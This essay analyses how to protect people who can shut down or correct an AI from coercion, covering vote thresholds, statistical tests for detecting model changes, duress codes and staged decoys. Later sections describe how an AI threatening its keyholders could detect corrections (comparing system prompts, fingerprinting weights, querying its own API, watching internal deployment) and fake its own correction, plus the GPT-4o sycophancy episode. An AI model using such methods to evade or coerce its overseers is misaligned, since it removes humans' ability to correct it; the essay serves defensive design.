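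Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and that Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. A Republican colleague, Brett Guthrie, also wants developers to maintain a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator John Kennedy argues that companies should control the switch and no government should. That would change whom a coercer has to threaten, but each company could still leave the decision to one person.

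A large public shutdown has already happened in the United States without such a law. *The Law of Stop* recounts how the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1. Anthropic said publicly that it was acting on a government order, and anyone who tried to use the models could see that it had obeyed.

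### How much one vote reveals

Suppose n keyholders vote in secret, and the AI shuts down if at least k of them approve. A coercer who can see only whether the AI stops orders one keyholder not to approve. Each of the others independently approves with probability q. The figures that follow are calculations from this simple model.

The keyholder's vote matters only if exactly k − 1 of the others approve. If fewer do, the AI keeps running whatever she decides, and if more do, it stops whatever she decides. Her influence, meaning the change that her decision makes to the probability of a shutdown, is therefore:

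influence = C(n − 1, k − 1) × q^(k − 1) × (1 − q)^(n − k)

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 people from the other n − 1.

Her influence is also the coercer's advantage, just as the chance of a tie was in an election that publishes only the winner. His best rule is to conclude that she obeyed if the AI keeps running. If she obeys, the AI keeps running when at most k − 1 of the others approve. If she disobeys, it keeps running only when at most k − 2 of them do. The difference between these two probabilities is the probability that exactly k − 1 of the others approve, which is her influence. He can't do better with another rule, because he sees only whether the AI is running. If he ignores that, his advantage is zero, and if he draws the opposite conclusion from it, his advantage is negative. His advantage is the same if he orders her to approve, since he then concludes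 that she obeyed if the AI shuts down.

| Rule for a shutdown | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole keyholder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of five | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Three of five | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| All five | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 51 of 101 | almost 0 | 0.08 | almost 0 |

If the AI also sometimes goes down on its own, every figure shrinks slightly. At a baseline rate of 2%, each is multiplied by 0.98, so the sole engineer's advantage is again 0.98. A correction smaller than a shutdown would give the coercer less if he might not notice it.

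Letting any one of five people stop the AI is attractive for safety, because a person who sees a danger can act without persuading anybody. But this rule exposes that person most when nobody else would act. Suppose an engineer has four colleagues, each with a 10% chance of stopping the AI that weekend. The AI always stops if she disobeys the man who threatened her, and it stops 34% of the time if she obeys, because a colleague acts. His advantage is the difference between these probabilities, 0.66, and it approaches 1 as her colleagues become less likely to act. If each colleague had a 90% chance of stopping the AI, she would be almost perfectly safe, but the AI would almost certainly stop even if she didn't stop it.

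Requiring three approvals protects her better in the first situation but makes her vote nearly useless. If her colleagues each approve 10% of the time, her approval raises the chance of a shutdown from 0.4% to 5.2%. The coercer's advantage is only 0.05 because her decision changes that chance so little.

No choice of threshold avoids this trade-off, as long as the coercer sees the outcome and the keyholder's decision affects nothing else. For her approval to guarantee a shutdown while his advantage stays below 0.05, the AI must stop more than 95% of the time without her approval. A voting rule can therefore protect someone who adds her vote to a shutdown that was likely anyway, but it can't give much protection to the only person who has noticed a problem and can stop the AI.

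Publishing the number of approvals would remove even the protection that the three-of-five rule gives. With q = 0.1, usually none of the other four keyholders approves, so a single approval is strong evidence that the keyholder under threat approved. The coercer's advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.66, and it would be 0.66 under any other threshold too. If the authority publishes the signers' names, as Petrie and Aarne's sample code would allow, the advantage is 1.

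### When keyholders see the same alarm

The formula assumes that keyholders decide independently, but they probably won't. They have the same test results and news, so when one sees a reason to stop the AI, the others often will too.

Suppose there is an alarm half the time, and each of the others approves with probability 0.9 when there is one and 0.1 when there isn't. Each person approves half the time overall, but they tend to do so together. Relative to independent decisions with q = 0.5, the coercer's advantage falls from 0.375 to about 0.05 under the three-of-five rule, but rises from 0.06 to 0.33 under the any-one-of-five rule. The advantage falls under the majority rule because a shared alarm makes a close vote less likely. It rises under the any-one rule because all the others are more likely to stay inactive at the same time.

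The average of 0.33 combines two very different situations. Under the any-one-of-five rule, the advantage against a keyholder is 0.0001 if she acts during an alarm and 0.66 if she acts without one. She can tell roughly which situation she is in before she decides. She can act safely if the danger is obvious to everyone, but she has little protection if only she has found it.

She could try to convince the others, but that would extend her influence beyond her own vote. Suppose the rule is three of five, and her arguments raise each colleague's probability of approving from 0.1 to 0.5. The AI stops 69% of the time if she argues for a shutdown and approves it, and 0.4% of the time if she stays silent and withholds her approval. The coercer's advantage is then 0.68, compared with 0.05 if she only votes, even if he never learns that there was a discussion. Votes are better hidden when keyholders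 don't talk to each other, but the group is then more likely to miss a danger that only one of them understands.

The model also assumes that a shutdown looks the same whoever caused it. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, including its connections to other software, the servers that run the model, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, so any of them could stop the agent, but each would leave different traces. A power cut at the data center, for example, would not point to the firm that manages the agent's software permissions. The keyholders can hide which of them acted only if they all operate the same switch.

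### Threatening several keyholders at once

If a shutdown requires approval from k of n keyholders, a coercer who wants to be certain that the AI keeps running must control n − k + 1 of them, so that too few remain to give k approvals. To be certain of forcing a shutdown, he must control k. When any one of five keyholders can shut the AI down, he must control all five to prevent a shutdown but only one to force it. When all five must approve, he needs one to prevent it and five to force it, and when three must approve, he needs three either way. Designers who mainly fear that someone will keep a dangerous AI running should therefore prefer a low threshold, even though it can leave a lone dissenter exposed.

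A keyholder's risk also changes when her colleagues are threatened. Suppose the coercer threatens all five keyholders, and the chance q that each one approves falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Under the any-one-of-five rule, his advantage over any one of them rises from 0.06 to 0.66, so every colleague who gives in makes defiance more dangerous for the rest. Under the three-of-five rule, the same threats make defiance safer by lowering his advantage from 0.375 to 0.05, but they also cut the chance that a keyholder's approval leads to a shutdown from 69% to 5%.

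A coercer who is willing to punish the whole group doesn't need to work out who disobeyed, just as a vote-buying broker can withhold payment from a whole polling station. Under the any-one-of-five rule with q = 0.1, a keyholder's approval then raises her own risk of punishment and each colleague's by 66 percentage points. If he instead punishes one of the five at random, her approval raises her own risk by about 13 points. A keyholder who would accept the danger to herself might still give in to protect her colleagues.

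Under the three-of-five rule, three keyholders could secretly agree to defy the man threatening them, and they would succeed in shutting the AI down. But he would know from the shutdown that at least three of the five people he threatened had disobeyed, so he could accuse any of them with at least a 60% chance of being right. The three would also have to trust each other beforehand, and one of them might report the plan to him.

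A much larger group hides one member's choice better, but it protects several threatened members less than it may seem to. In an evenly divided group of 101 that needs 51 approvals, the coercer's advantage over one member is 0.08, as in an even election with 100 other voters. But if he threatens ten members and wants to know whether all ten obeyed or all ten defied him, his advantage is about 0.7. To be certain of preventing a shutdown, he would need to control 51 people, which might be beyond most criminals but not beyond a state. A group that size would also struggle to act quickly in an emergency. If the signers are to change the rules every ten minutes, as Davidad suggests, 51 of them would have to understand the danger and respond within that time.

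## Changes to deployed AI models: what outsiders notice

The figures for voting rules are based on the assumption that a coercer can see whether the AI has stopped. He may miss a correction smaller than a shutdown, which makes it safer for a keyholder to defy him. If he notices 60% of a sole keyholder's corrections but also sees a suspicious change on 10% of the weekends when she obeys, his advantage is 0.5, the difference between the two rates.

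### Halted services, withdrawn abilities and quiet updates

Halting a service, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June 2026, is the easiest correction for outsiders to notice, because a single unanswered request reveals it.

A withdrawn ability is a little harder to notice because the rest of the service continues. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped driving passengers on freeways but kept serving city streets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

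According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the order became public only on November 17. A coercer could have found out without waiting six days for the news, by booking a ride between two places joined by a freeway and watching whether the car took it.

A coercer would still have needed to work out who made the decision. A Waymo manager whom he had ordered to keep the cars on freeways could have blamed the DMV in California, but not in Phoenix, where the company acted voluntarily. Official records can narrow the search further. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes an earlier restriction on freeway driving. It names the internal committee that imposed the restriction and gives the date in April when the committee began to meet. A coercer who had threatened a member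 could learn from the filing that her committee had acted, but not how she voted.

Changes to how an AI behaves in rare situations are much harder to see. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of the officer, drove on and crashed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the company began sending its cars a software fix in mid-September. Waymo finished the update on November 6 and announced the recall on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars' behavior had therefore been changing for about two months before the announcement, but few passengers could have noticed, since the fix matters only when something blocks the car's view of an officer. A coercer who wanted to check for the change would have had to recreate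 that situation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Retraining a chatbot can change its answers on every subject without removing any feature. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

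OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It didn't announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The public noticed within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old model back first and paying users got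 it later on Tuesday. For some hours, anyone with both a free and a paid account could have compared the two versions side by side.

Outsiders were better at detecting the change than at explaining it. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to examples collected by the developer Simon Willison and the academic Ethan Mollick, and to a change in the system prompt that might have caused the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery to training and mentioned changes to the system prompt only as a remedy.

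OpenAI's first statement, on April 29, said little except that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin", but had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. Three days later OpenAI published the timeline, the details of the training, and the fact that some testers had raised concerns. Although it named nobody, a coercer who had ordered one of those testers to keep quiet would have learned that somebody had spoken up. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, which would make later corrections easier to notice.

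However, the public does not reliably notice when a deployed model changes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that these faults went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### Testing whether a model has changed

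A coercer who doesn't want to wait for complaints can test the model himself. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, he has to collect many answers before and after the suspected change and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The most he can learn from one answer is the total variation distance between the probabilities of the model's possible answers before and after the change, the same sum that Küsters and colleagues used to measure how much an election result reveals.

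Early versions of this test were expensive. In 2023, researchers compared versions of ChatGPT by putting thousands of questions to them. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day, but its creator gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a far cheaper method for services that reveal how probable the model considered each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). It works as follows:

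1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one word in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. Repeat this, ten times in the main experiments, and average the log probability of each candidate.
3. Do the same at a later date, and calculate how far the averages have moved on average.
4. Shuffle the old and new replies together many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

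The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Their test scored 0.915, and running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two older methods scored 0.878 and 0.670, and would cost $332 and $146 for the same schedule. The new test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is a small adjustment to the model based on one example.

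Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reveal these probabilities. The 2026 paper therefore introduced a test that needs only the words a model produces. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first word. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, even after a slight change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If two words are tied, though, the slightest change can put one ahead. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the randomness approaches zero, the strength of the signal relative to the noise falls to zero for an ordinary prompt, but when two words are tied, it grows without limit for nearly all small changes.

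Suppose an unchanged model answers such a prompt with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and any correction makes it give the same answer every time. The coercer asks three times and concludes that the model has changed if all three answers match. He is always right about a changed model, but an unchanged one also gives three matching answers 25% of the time, so his advantage is 0.75. If he uses five such prompts and requires three matching answers on each, he mistakes an unchanged model for a changed one only about once in 1,000 tests, and his advantage is 0.999 after fifteen requests.

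Real changes don't break every tie so neatly. With five prompts and three requests for each, the test scored 0.9 on altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only the words scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried.

### Routine updates as cover

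These tests show that something has changed, but not what or why. New hardware or software can slightly alter a model's answers even if the model itself hasn't changed. A keyholder might therefore hope that a coercer will mistake her correction for routine maintenance.

That depends on how often such changes happen. For a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Fireworks's services averaged 2.2 a year, while the 19 from OpenAI had none. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

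In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 services showed a lasting change within 23 days, a rate of about 2.4 changes per service per year. In one of the eight cases, the provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. ChatGPT changed more often than most of these services, since OpenAI counted five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o in about a year.

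The table shows the coercer's advantage if he has forbidden any change during a particular week, assuming that he detects every change, the keyholder's correction always takes effect, and unrelated changes occur at random.

| Unrelated changes | Per year | Chance of one in a given week | Coercer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average service in the 2025 study | 0.86 | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Average service in the 2026 study | 2.4 | 4.5% | 0.95 |
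| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 5 | 9% | 0.91 |
| Once a week on average (hypothetical) | 52 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Three times a week on average (hypothetical) | 156 | 95% | 0.05 |

Routine updates at the observed rates therefore do little to hide a keyholder's correction, even from a coercer who can't tell one change from another. He can also date a change more precisely than assumed in the table. Hourly tests could narrow it down to a day, and even at GPT-4o's five updates a year, the chance of an unrelated change on any particular day is only 1.4%. The keyholder could hide her correction better by waiting to release it with a planned update, much as game companies punish cheaters in groups, but the dangerous behavior would continue in the meantime.

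A company could protect its keyholders by changing its models several times a week, but this would harm its customers. Developers need their products to keep working, and researchers need to repeat their experiments. Outsiders also look for changes to catch abuse. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents. Constant changes that hid a threatened keyholder's correction could also hide a rogue employee's change.

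A shutdown can pass for an ordinary outage only if it lasts no longer than outages usually do. Suppose an AI fails at some point on 2% of weekends, but only one failure in twenty lasts the whole weekend. A coercer who sees the AI come back after an hour learns little. If it stays down from Saturday morning until Monday, the coercer has good reason to suspect a deliberate shutdown, because ordinary outages last that long on only 0.1% of weekends.

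An experiment is also a weak excuse for a visible change. OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users before release, so a coercer who sees a change might be in the trial group. He can check by opening a second account. If a trial includes 1% of accounts at random, the chance that both of his are in it is one in 10,000. The keyholder could limit the correction itself to a random 1% of users, and the coercer would probably miss it, but the other 99% would still be using the uncorrected AI.

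### A coercer who names the behavior

In practice, the coercer will usually care about a particular behavior, such as whether the AI still helps with a certain kind of fraud. He can test only that and ignore every other change.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, has a simple measure that shows the difference this makes. It counts how often two versions of a system treat the same request differently:

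D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random from some collection, and g is what a version does with it, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a human. Suppose a correction makes the AI refuse one kind of request that it always used to answer, and one request in 10,000 is of that kind. Over all requests, D is 0.0001, and an ordinary user will probably never notice the change. But the coercer can choose the collection, and if he sends only requests of that kind, D is 1.

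If the behavior varies from one attempt to the next, the coercer needs more requests, though often not many. Suppose the AI refuses 10% of the time before the correction and 90% afterwards. One request gives him an advantage of 0.8, and the majority result of five requests gives him 0.98. A subtler correction protects the keyholder better because it takes more requests to detect. If refusals rise only from 50% to 60%, he needs about 270 requests for an advantage of 0.9, and if they rise to 55%, he needs about 1,100. Even 1,100 short requests would cost little on most commercial models, and a correction that changes a dangerous behavior so little may not be very useful.

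Repeating the same request also removes a large source of false alarms. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector that looked for signs of hidden malicious instructions in a model's answers. It wrongly flagged 92% of normal answers to realistic, varied requests when it compared them with a general baseline. When it compared each answer only with earlier answers to the same prompt, false alarms fell to 30%, and it still caught every strong attack. That is equivalent to raising the coercer's advantage from 0.08 to 0.70. The detector caught only 60% of attacks that left no trace in the model's answers. A correction might be similarly hard to detect if it changed only what an AI does out of the coercer's sight, such as which files it may open.

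Unrelated updates give the keyholder almost no cover against this kind of test. If a provider makes five updates a year and one in twenty changes the behavior that the coercer named, the coercer would see such a change by coincidence about once in four years. His advantage over a given week would be above 0.99. Claiming that the company had only replaced some hardware would not help the keyholder either, because new hardware is unlikely to make a model start refusing one particular request.

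A keyholder ordered to make a change has a somewhat better excuse, because updates take time to reach everyone. OpenAI took two days to release its GPT-4o update, and Waymo took almost two months to send out the hand-signal fix. Until the release is complete, she could tell the coercer that the change has not reached his account yet.

She might also show the coercer what he wants to see. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test requests and send them to the original model while everybody else gets a substitute. A provider protecting its keyholder could use the same trick to stage obedience. Chauvin and colleagues expect the trick to create inconsistencies that outsiders could find. A coercer could check for them by having a friend send the same request from another account. When the AI's behavior is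 dangerous, the trick has a more basic problem, because it leaves the uncorrected AI available to the person making threats.

### An AI that checks itself

An AI that threatens its own keyholder might learn of a correction without sending any test requests. Its system prompt is part of the text it works from, so it could compare its current instructions with an earlier copy if it had managed to store one. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on Sunday night, such a system could have seen the change in its next conversation, while most users were still waiting for an explanation.

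If an AI model could read the files that contain its weights, it could calculate a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if any number in the files changes. Comparing two fingerprints involves no random sampling, so one check would detect even the smallest retraining, though it would not show what the retraining was for. The retrained model might not carry out the old model's threat, so the old model would probably need outside help with the checking, as it would after a shutdown.

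Access to a company's internal systems would be more dangerous, because it could reveal a correction before it took effect. OpenAI trains a candidate model, runs automated tests, asks experts to try it and then releases it to a few users before everyone else. An AI that helped with the company's engineering might see the training job or the test results, or notice its own share of the workload falling as the company moved users to another version. It could then threaten people while they were still deciding whether to go ahead, whereas a human coercer watching from outside can usually only punish a correction afterwards.

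Companies could deny an AI access to its own weights, its deployment schedule and the computers that train its successor, but they would lose some of its engineering help. An AI agent with internet access and a small budget might still be able to test itself from outside by sending requests to its own public service like any other customer. For the services in the 2026 study, hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents a year.

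## Duress codes: a secret alarm behind a normal response

A coercer who can easily test an AI will notice most of the corrections he cares about. A duress code avoids this problem because the system still does what he demanded. The code looks like an ordinary password but secretly signals that someone is threatening the user. Burglar alarms have had such codes since at least the 1980s.

### The user, the system and the coercer

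Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, describe a user, the system she logs in to, and a coercer who watches what she types. They assume the system is on her side. When she enters a duress code, the system can do something that neither she nor the coercer can see, such as calling the police. Clark and Hengartner call this an unobserved reaction. The system can also change what the user and the coercer see, for example by showing a smaller bank balance, which is an observable response.

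They make four assumptions about the coercer:

- He knows how the system works, though he doesn't know her codes.
- He can see every code she enters, or make her reveal it and enter it himself.
- He can make her log in repeatedly, with a different code each time, unless the system prevents it.
- He can make her write down all the codes she knows and then pick one at random, so that she can't choose which one he uses.

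Designers also need to know how long the coercer can stay. A robber has to leave within minutes, but an employer or a violent partner may be able to watch someone for months.

### Forcing both codes

In the simplest scheme, each user has one genuine code and one duress code. An office worker's genuine code might be 1234 and her duress code 1243. Both open the door, but the duress code also calls the police. An intruder who can't escape before the police arrive has to avoid setting off the alarm, so he can't make her enter both codes. The best he can do is make her write both down and pick one himself, which gives him a 50% chance of avoiding the alarm. If she had nine duress codes and he picked from all ten codes, his chance would be 10%.

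The scheme fails against a coercer who needs only one genuine login. Clark and Hengartner imagine a cash machine that pays out marked bills when a customer enters her duress code. A robber can't recognize the marked bills on the spot, but he can later, so he makes her withdraw money with each code and takes both bundles. One of them must be unmarked, so he doesn't need to know which code was genuine.

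They fix this by locking the account whenever someone enters two different valid codes within a set period. The customer can use the same code as often as she likes, but if the robber makes her enter a different one, the account locks for longer than he can wait. He leaves with only the first bundle, which is marked if she was free to choose which code to enter first.

It would be simpler to lock the account whenever someone enters the duress code, but the lock would then expose her. The robber could threaten to hurt her if the account locked, so she would have to use the genuine code. For a duress code to protect her, the visible response must not depend on which code was genuine:

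P(response | genuine code) = P(response | duress code)

Every response the coercer can see must look normal given what he already knows. If he saw the victim withdraw money normally ten minutes earlier, he knows she used her genuine code then. When the account locks after her next attempt, he can tell she entered the duress code.

Locking doesn't help against a coercer who can wait, and in an online election he could use it to stop the user from voting. For these cases, Clark and Hengartner propose an almost unlimited supply of duress codes. The user's genuine code is five words from a dictionary. Any other five dictionary words are a duress code, and the system rejects everything else as a typing error. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² combinations, so the user can make up a new code whenever the coercer demands one, as a voter can with fake credentials.

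A coercer could still force his victim to reset her code and watch her choose the new one. Clark and Hengartner therefore recommend setting important codes in person, somewhere he can't follow. Qiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about last-minute coercion in elections, where a voter must already have the secret when she is threatened.

### Cash machines, cockpits and cryptocurrency

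In 2009 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study emergency PINs that would call the police from a cash machine. The FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) said that no cash machine had ever offered them, despite a persistent rumor that entering a PIN backwards summons help. There was therefore no direct evidence on whether emergency PINs work.

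The staff had several reasons for doubt. Some research suggested that most robbers strike after the customer has taken out the money, when it is too late to enter a code. Police reached only about a quarter of reported robberies within five minutes. Banks also feared that a frightened customer would fumble and anger the robber, though the FTC found no evidence for or against this.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo put alarm buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California. Within six months, the buttons had produced 500 alarms, none of them genuine, and the police had asked for the buttons to be removed. A code is harder to enter by accident than a button is to press, but crime at cash machines is rare. Illinois regulators estimated one crime per 3.5 million transactions. If customers mistakenly entered the emergency PIN once in 100,000 transactions,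 there would be 35 false alarms for every genuine one, even if every victim managed to use the code.

Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, quotes Jon Callas's objection that people under duress are especially likely to make mistakes with a code they have never practiced. This is less of a problem for keyholders, who are few and could rehearse. The inventor of one emergency-PIN system told the FTC that cash machines already had a similar code for the employees who refill them, but FTC staff couldn't verify this. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025), a survey of 281 people, found support for duress codes in critical institutions and in banking. The survey measured what people thought would be useful and didn't test whether they could use a code under threat.

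Pilots do have an official duress code. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Unlawful Interference*, a pilot who can't speak freely during a hijacking can set the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, to 7500. The controller then asks the pilot to verify the code. If the pilot confirms it or doesn't answer, the controller asks no more questions, follows the flight and notifies the authorities. Treating silence as confirmation is sensible, since the hijacker may be listening. But the question breaks Clark and Hengartner's rule, because a hijacker who knows the procedure can recognize it. The FAA presumably accepts this risk because pilots sometimes select the wrong code.

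A duress code also fails if the people who receive it don't act on it. In March 1942 German counter-intelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), and made him keep transmitting to London. He left out the deliberate errors meant to show he was free. SOE ignored their absence and went on sending agents, whom the Germans arrested as they landed. The Germans captured 54 agents in the operation, and only four survived.

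Some cryptocurrency wallets have a PIN that secretly erases the keys on the device. user1's preprint, *The Deadly Race* (2026), argues that this may not protect the owner from a violent thief. The maker of such a wallet tells owners to keep a backup, and a thief who knows this can keep threatening the owner to get it. If he finds the backup but needs time to use it, he may fear that she will move the money first, which gives him a reason to kill her. user1 therefore proposes that a design leave a thief either no way to take the money or a way that the owner can't interrupt.

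A design that requires a second person's approval can meet this standard, but only if the thief can't reach that person. A thief can also coerce a co-signer who is in the same house. The preprint also classifies 352 recorded attacks, but user1 warns that the figures are rough because they depend on which attacks the media reported.

The same reasoning applies to a sole keyholder. If a coercer expects her to stop the AI as soon as he leaves, he has a reason not to let her go. He has less reason to hold her if a colleague in another city could stop it anyway.

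### Hiding the alarm from the system

Clark and Hengartner assume that the system is on the user's side, which is false if the AI is the coercer or if the coercer controls the company's computers. *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (Harsha and Atallah, 2019) describes a scheme designed to resist a coercer who has full access to the system and has compromised several administrators.

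Each user has a password and a keyword from a fixed list, such as the names of birds. Any other bird on the list signals duress, and the system rejects a word that isn't on the list. The system stores an encrypted random number, r, for each user. At each login it replaces r with:

r × k⁻¹ × k′

Here k is her genuine keyword and k′ is the one she has just entered, both converted to numbers. The encryption lets the system multiply these numbers without decrypting them. If the keywords match, they cancel out and r stays the same; otherwise r changes. Randomness in the encryption hides whether r has changed. Only an outside authority, such as the police, can decrypt the result and compare it with the original r.

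An AI that could read every file on the company's servers would not find the alarm there. But if it had recorded what the keyholder typed on ordinary days, it could presumably notice that she had entered a different bird, so she would need to enter her keyword on a device that the AI couldn't monitor.

Another problem arises when a coercer threatens several keyholders at once. *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* (Stefanov and Atallah, 2010) requires that the coercer be unable to tell which of his victims are cooperating. Keyholders should therefore not share a genuine keyword. If five people shared one, a coercer could question them separately, and if four said "heron" and one said "wren", he would know whom to suspect.

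### What a silent alarm can do for a keyholder

Suppose the engineer's AI is due to shut down on Friday night, and the man threatening her brother comes to her office to make her cancel the shutdown. She logs in with her duress code. The system cancels the shutdown and also sends the police to her brother's house. Once her brother is safe, she can stop the AI, and the man can no longer hurt him to punish her.

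This works because help can reach her brother without any visible change to the AI. But the AI keeps running in the meantime. If the police take six hours to find her brother, that delay may be acceptable for an AI that gives bad advice, but not for one that is breaking into hospital computers. The alarm also doesn't help if the coercer is a state that controls the police.

A duress code that satisfies Clark and Hengartner's rule can't shut the AI down directly, or make a shutdown any more likely. The rule requires the man's advantage to be zero, and as with a keyholder's vote, that advantage would equal whatever the code added to the chance of a shutdown.

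A bank can pay the robber and call the police because these are separate actions. When a coercer has forbidden a shutdown, the protective action is the shutdown itself, which he is watching for. Sending the alarm to a colleague who then stops the AI has the same problem, unless the colleague waits until the coercer can no longer carry out his threat.

### Staging obedience

If the coercer demands a change, the system could pretend to make it. Clark and Hengartner discuss a server that responds to a duress code by showing false credit card numbers. Similarly, if a criminal orders a keyholder to remove an AI's restriction on helping with fraud and she enters her duress code, separate software could start sending his requests to a decoy that seems willing to help, while the restriction stays in place for everyone else.

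The decoy would have to cover every account he might use, and if he worked for the company, its logs and dashboards would have to show the change too. The decoy's answers would also have to look useful without being useful, like the marked bills. This is possible when he can't judge an answer quickly, as with a long plan for a scam. But he can run a program or try a stolen password immediately, and if he orders the AI to send him money, the money has to arrive.

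Staging is harder when the coercer has forbidden a correction. The keyholder would have to correct the AI while showing him one that still seemed uncorrected. Giving him the old version would leave him with a dangerous AI, so the keyholder would have to show him a harmless imitation of the dangerous behavior. The statistical tests that Chauvin and colleagues developed might still expose the imitation.

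A fake shutdown is easier, because the AI only has to stop answering, but its users still lose the service. Faking one is therefore worthwhile only if the AI also does important work that the coercer can't see, such as managing a hospital's power supply.

Any deception becomes harder to keep up over time. Clark and Hengartner point out that a system that picks fake responses at random from a limited set will eventually repeat one, and the coercer can recognize the repeat as fake. With 20 prepared responses, a repeat is more likely than not by the sixth attempt. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) describes a related limit for someone who hides real computations among decoys. She must prepare the decoys in advance and can't create new consistent ones once the coercion starts, so each one she reveals leaves her with fewer.

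A language model could invent new fakes indefinitely, but each would have to agree with the earlier ones and with anything the coercer could check elsewhere. If every check had a 1% chance of exposing the deception, hourly checks would have a 38% chance of exposing it over a 48-hour weekend and an 82% chance over a week.

### If an AI could fake its own correction

Staged obedience could also deceive everyone else. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, anyone could check by trying to use them. That check would be much less convincing if people knew the company had a system for faking withdrawals.

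If the coercer has the same access as the public, he can run any test the public can, so protecting the keyholder from him necessarily weakens public checks. If staging limits his advantage in distinguishing a real change from a staged one to 0.05, no public test can achieve a higher advantage.

An AI that staged the change itself would be even more worrying. Its developers would have trained it to fake a correction, which is what a dangerous AI would need to do to escape their control. It might also treat a genuine order as coerced and only pretend to obey.

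The best reply is to let the system make an AI look more dangerous than it is, but never safer. In the fraud example, a restriction would appear to the criminal to be gone when it was still in place. A safety researcher who reached the decoy by mistake would get a false alarm rather than false reassurance. The system would never fake a shutdown or a safety correction, so an AI that appeared to have stopped would really have stopped. Software outside the AI would decide who saw the decoy, so nobody would have to train the AI to fake its own correction.

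People would still need a way to check that the company followed this rule, because software that can hide an intact restriction can also hide a missing one. Independent inspectors could privately examine the software and the AI, but the coercer could threaten the inspectors. Clark and Hengartner found a similar conflict in online elections. A voter who distrusts the server wants proof that it discarded the ballots she cast under duress, but the coercer could use the same proof against her.

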